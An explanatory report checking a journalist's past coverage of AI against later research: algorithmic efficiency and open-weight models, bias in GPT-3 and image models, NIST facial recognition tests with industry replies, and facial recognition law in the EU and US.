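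Later research makes the passage look both too cautious and too hopeful. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found a shorter halving time of about nine months, partly because AlexNet's score is a low target that hides some of the progress. But Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the gains in language models depend heavily on scale. An older design needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They estimated that better methods had given small projects less than a 100-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, compared with a common estimate of 22,000-fold. Their models were tiny, so the figures for large ones are extrapolations. If they are right, the labs with the most compute have also gained the most from efficiency.

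*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) is more optimistic about small developers. In its model, they eventually catch up as long as some new techniques keep spreading through the industry, but the paper says this would happen more slowly if the leading companies kept their best methods secret.

### Open models in 2025 and 2026

Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year. If the compute needed for the same result halves every 16 months, efficiency grows only about 1.7-fold a year. If it halves every nine months, efficiency grows about 2.5-fold.

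Access has nevertheless improved far beyond what EleutherAI could offer. Many companies now publish open-weight models, which anyone can download. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best of these trailed the best closed models by an average of three months on an index combining many benchmarks. By May 2026 it put the gap at four months. The gap was wider for some skills, such as cyber capabilities, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October 2026.

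Benchmarks may overstate how good open models are. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores. Even so, academics can now study the inner workings of a model that is months behind the best, which is much of what Leahy wanted in 2021.

Volunteers still can't build one. Researchers who rely on open models therefore depend on companies that can afford to train them and choose to give them away. Interconnects expected the Chinese labs among these companies to start running short of funding as early as the second half of 2026, and expected this to affect their models three to nine months later.

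## What did he report about biased data and facial recognition, and does it hold up?

Wiggers reported that AI systems learn prejudices from their training data, and that facial recognition makes more mistakes with Black people's faces than with white people's. Research supports both claims. His numbers are less reliable, and in one article he drew a conclusion about a whole industry from the results of six companies.

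Two of the main articles, both from the second half of 2020, have no byline in VentureBeat's stored copies. One covers a study of image models and the other government tests of facial recognition. Wiggers almost certainly wrote both, because they share wording with an AI Weekly column he signed in October 2021.

### Stereotypes in language and image models

In his stock passage on language models, Wiggers gives the usual explanation of dataset bias. If people on the web often mention a group alongside crime or violence, a model trained on their writing learns that association along with grammar and facts, and may repeat it.

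Researchers at Stanford and McMaster University gave GPT-3 the words "Two Muslims walk into a" 100 times, and 66% of its completions involved violence, according to Stanford HAI's *Rooting Out Anti-Muslim Bias in Popular Language Model GPT-3* (2021). The figure was 20% for Christians or Sikhs and below 10% for Jews, Buddhists or atheists. GPT-3 was making up violent events rather than repeating headlines. Putting "Muslims are hardworking" before the prompt cut the violent completions by almost a third, and the six most effective adjectives brought them down to about 20%.

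In *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, Steed and Caliskan (2021) looked for similar associations in pictures. They tested OpenAI's iGPT and Google's SimCLRv2, which had both learned from ImageNet, a large collection of photos from the web, without using the photos' labels.

An image model turns every picture into an embedding, a list of numbers, and pictures with something in common tend to get similar lists. To test for a stereotype about careers, the researchers needed four sets of pictures: men, women, work and family. For each man, they calculated his picture's average similarity to the work pictures and subtracted its average similarity to the family pictures. They did the same for each woman. The size of the bias was then:

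(average score for men − average score for women) ÷ standard deviation of all the scores

Zero means no difference between the groups, and 0.8 or more counts as large. The researchers also regrouped the pictures of men and women in every possible way to see how often chance alone would produce a gap that big.

The career bias was 0.62 in iGPT and 0.74 in SimCLRv2. Both models associated white people with tools and Black people with weapons. Eight of 15 biases that psychologists had measured in people, including a harmless preference for flowers over insects, appeared in at least one model.

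Wiggers reported these findings in VentureBeat accurately but left out the seven tests that found nothing significant. He named age, disability, religion and sexuality among the categories the researchers had collected pictures for, and readers would have assumed that the models were biased on all of them. He also omitted the most basic race test, which checked whether white faces were closer than Black faces to pleasant pictures and found no significant bias in either model. But that test used only six faces per group, and Steed and Caliskan warned that a null result from so few pictures doesn't show that a model is free of bias. A later test with 40 faces per group found a large bias of 1.16 in iGPT.

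The article describes ImageNet 2012 as having 200 object classes, when it has 1,000. Wiggers evidently copied the error from Steed and Caliskan, whose text he followed closely, sometimes almost word for word without quotation marks. He also wrote that the biases were "likely attributable" to imbalances in ImageNet. That is a reasonable explanation, but the researchers hadn't tested it by training a model on more balanced photos.

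In another experiment, the researchers cropped portraits below the neck and had iGPT fill in the rest. Wiggers reported that for six of the ten portraits, at least one of the eight completions showed a bikini or low-cut top. One of the portraits was of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a member of Congress. Wiggers seems to have used an earlier version of the paper. The final version uses artificial faces to avoid harming real people, and it shows the difference between the sexes more clearly. Of the completions for women, 52.5% showed a bikini or low-cut top. Of those for men, 7.5% showed them shirtless or in a low-cut top, and 42.5% showed them in suits or other work clothes.

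### The analysis of NIST's tests

Wiggers treated these results as unsurprising because many studies had found bias in facial recognition. But misidentifying faces is a different problem from stereotyping. A model can associate Black people with weapons without confusing two Black men's faces, or the reverse.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests how often facial recognition software makes that kind of mistake. In December 2019 it published results by race, sex and age for 189 algorithms from 99 developers. Many were 10 to 100 times more likely to misidentify a Black or East Asian face than a white one, according to Scientific American's *How NIST Tested Facial Recognition Algorithms for Racial Bias*. Algorithms from Asian developers didn't have the same trouble with Asian faces, which suggests that more varied training data would help.

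In 2020 Wiggers tried to find out whether facial recognition software was getting better. He used NIST's results on police mugshots to compare two algorithms per vendor by their false match rates, the share of comparisons between two different people that the software wrongly accepts as the same person.

Rank One, whose software Detroit's police used, improved for every group between November 2019 and July 2020. Wiggers put its latest rate at one to two false matches per 1,000 for Black men and two to three for Black women. TrueFace, which had a contract with the US Air Force, saw its rate for Black women rise from between 10 and 15 per 1,000 to between 15 and 20. NtechLab, a supplier to the city of Moscow, improved for white people, but its rate for Black men rose from just over 2.5 per 1,000 to nearly 5. Of the other three companies he discussed, AnyVision and RealNetworks got better with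 Black women and worse with Black men, while Gorilla Technologies got worse with both.

Wiggers concluded in VentureBeat that this "cast doubt on the notion" that algorithms were getting better at recognizing people of color, but the evidence is too thin to support that. He had results for six companies, and half of them had improved with Black women. Around that time NIST's tests covered 221 algorithms from 150 organizations, according to Biometric Update's *Rank One says latest NIST test results show its consistent face biometrics*. Two versions of a product, at most about a year apart, also can't establish a trend even for one company.

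He also didn't give the thresholds. The software scores how similar two faces are and counts them as a match if the score reaches a threshold. A stricter threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more real ones, so a false match rate means little without the threshold. Wiggers did warn that companies adjust their software before customers use it and that NIST's results may not reflect performance in the field.

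His arithmetic was worse. He wrote that a false match rate of 0.0001 means one mistake in 1,000, when it means one in 10,000. He gave most companies' rates as decimals, which the error doesn't affect, but he gave Rank One's only in words, so readers can't tell whether those figures are ten times too high.

He then wrote that Rank One's errors could add up because about 3.4 million of Detroit's "over 4 million" residents were Black. Detroit had about 670,000 residents in 2018, nearly four fifths of them Black. The larger figure is for the whole metropolitan area, and Wiggers seems to have applied the city's percentage to it. In any case, the number of errors depends on how many photos the police search with and how many faces they compare each one with, not on the number of residents.

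He also cited police records showing that 96 of the 98 photos Detroit officers had run through the software were of Black suspects. That share is high even for Detroit and may point to bias in policing, but it doesn't show how accurate the software was.

### The industry's reply and the latest results

Companies that sell facial recognition, and groups sympathetic to them, argue that such reporting ignores how good the best software is. Rank One (now ROC), which had an obvious interest in making that argument, complained of "politically motivated articles" in *Race and Face Recognition Accuracy Common Misconceptions* (2019) and described NIST's tests as the only reliable public source on accuracy by race. Wiggers used the same tests a year later.

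The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that receives money from technology companies, replied to NIST's 2019 study within weeks. ITIF's *The Critics Were Wrong* examined 17 of the most accurate algorithms at a threshold that gave one false match per 10,000 comparisons of white men. More than half gave at most three false matches per 10,000 for Black men, Asian men and white women. Those rates are low, but they can be three times the rate for white men, and the list leaves out Black women. ITIF also accepted that most of the algorithms NIST tested did better with men and lighter-skinned people.

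The Security Industry Association, a trade group for companies that sell security technology, made a similar argument. Its *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* gives an example in which the false match rate is 0.1% for Black women, ten times the rate for white men. The association pointed out that even the higher rate is only one in 1,000. But police often compare one photo with a database. At these rates, comparing a photo of a Black woman with photos of 100,000 other Black women would produce about 100 false matches, while the same search for a white man among white men would produce about ten.

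The Security Industry Association updated its main reply, *What Science Really Says About Facial Recognition Accuracy and Bias Concerns*, in July 2026. According to the reply, each of the 100 best algorithms was over 99.5% accurate on mugshots of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Nearly all did slightly worse with white men. But these figures measure missed matches, when the software fails to recognize that two photos show the same person. Wiggers had compared false matches, which can lead police to an innocent person.

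The association has a better point about NIST's visa photos. If someone applies under two names, a correct match between their photos counts as an error, and the association blames such fraud for some of the worst results in 2019. That objection doesn't affect Wiggers's analysis, which used mugshots.

NIST still finds large gaps in false match rates between demographic groups. Its *FRTE Demographics* compares people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, with a threshold that allows three false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a set of NIST slides from June, gives one algorithm's results for men aged 20 to 35. About one comparison in 24,000 was a false match for men born in Eastern Europe, against one in 1,550 for men born in West Africa.

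The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) makes a more thorough version of Wiggers's comparison. The researchers followed eight leading companies that had each submitted at least four versions of their algorithms to NIST, and measured the gaps in false matches between West Africans and Eastern Europeans, women and men, and older and younger people. Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One had narrowed all three gaps, SenseTime's had grown, and the other four companies had mixed results. Meanwhile, overall accuracy had improved so much that the absolute differences between groups were shrinking.

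Wiggers was therefore right that progress was uneven and that general improvement might not close the gap, but wrong to suggest that the software wasn't getting better for people of color.

Police also don't always use the latest software. In December 2025, British testers reported worrying results on accuracy and bias for a 2020 program still in use on the UK's national police database, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

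### The 96% claim

The least defensible number in these articles is in the one about image models, where Wiggers wrote that tests by NIST and the Gender Shades project suggested facial recognition could be "wildly inaccurate, misclassifying people upwards of 96% of the time."

Gender Shades, a 2018 study from MIT, can't be the source. It tested software that classifies faces as male or female, not software that identifies people, and the highest error rate it found was nearly 35%, for darker-skinned women. The Security Industry Association complains that journalists confuse the two kinds of software, and in this case it is right. The Federation of American Scientists makes the same distinction.

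NIST did record some error rates above 96%. ITIF noted that the worst algorithms in NIST's 2019 tests missed up to 99% of real matches, for both Black and white people. But NIST accepts anyone's software, including experimental programs that are never used outside the lab, so those results don't describe the programs that police and companies were using.

The number may have come from James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, who estimated at a public meeting in June 2020 that the software would misidentify people about 96% of the time if officers relied on it alone. Wiggers wrote about Detroit's system that year, so he could easily have seen the remark. If that was his source, he presented an official's rough guess as a benchmark result.

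Craig's guess is also a poor measure of how well the software compares faces. Police systems often return a fixed number of candidates for a person to review, no matter how weak the resemblance is. If a system always returns eight different people, at least seven are wrong even when it works perfectly.

### The European Parliament's vote and the law since

In his October 2021 VentureBeat column, Wiggers cited a European Parliament resolution to argue for regulating facial recognition in the United States. The non-binding resolution called for a ban on police use of the technology in public places. By contrast, he wrote, ten US federal agencies planned to expand their use of it by 2023. He also wrote that police had wrongly arrested at least three Black men after false matches. Some cities and states had passed their own rules, but he thought "more comprehensive guidelines" were necessary.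 He expected the bills in Congress to stay stalled.

He reused several passages from the NIST article. One, almost unchanged, cites a Georgetown Law report on police running searches with composite sketches and with photos of celebrities who looked like suspects. In one case, a detective who thought a suspect looked like the actor Woody Harrelson searched with Harrelson's picture. The passage was worth keeping because better software won't fix this problem.

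The list of cities that had banned police use is also nearly the same, except that Portland, Oregon, is missing. Wiggers added that Maine had approved a ballot initiative against use by police and city agencies. In fact, voters in the city of Portland, Maine, approved it in November 2020. The state had passed its own law restricting police use by the time the column appeared.

Two of his statistics made the case look stronger than it was. He wrote that London's police system had mistakenly targeted "four out of five innocent people as wanted suspects." University of Essex researchers had found that only 8 of the 42 matches they examined were verifiably correct. So four out of five people the system flagged were not confirmed as suspects, but it didn't flag most of the people who walked past. Wiggers also wrote that "only half" of American adults trusted the police to use facial recognition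 responsibly, but the Pew Research Center's figure was 56%.

The column quotes no police officer or company and mentions no benefits. The Federation of American Scientists, which also wants tighter rules, notes that police in New Delhi used facial recognition to identify almost 3,000 missing children.

The European Union has since passed a weaker law than the Parliament wanted. Its AI Act of 2024 bans live facial recognition by police in public places, but allows it for purposes such as preventing terrorist attacks and finding kidnapping victims or suspects in serious crimes. Tracol (2025), in *The use of facial recognition technologies by law enforcement authorities*, called this a partial ban with "many broad exceptions." The ban also doesn't cover searches of recorded images, which police in 16 member states were already using.

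Wiggers was right about Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), lawmakers were still debating facial recognition in May 2026. One pending bill would stop the federal government from using it to verify people's identity.

States and cities have gone further. Maryland limits police use of facial recognition to certain serious crimes and requires prosecutors or police to tell defense lawyers when it was used. Montana and Utah require a warrant. San Francisco and Boston ban police from using it, and Detroit's police now need evidence beyond a software match before putting someone in a lineup.

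By March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists had counted at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States after mistaken facial recognition matches. One happened in New York, where the rules already required police to treat a match as only a lead. After the software suggested Trevis Williams, the victim picked him out of a photo lineup, and police arrested him. He was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had first described.
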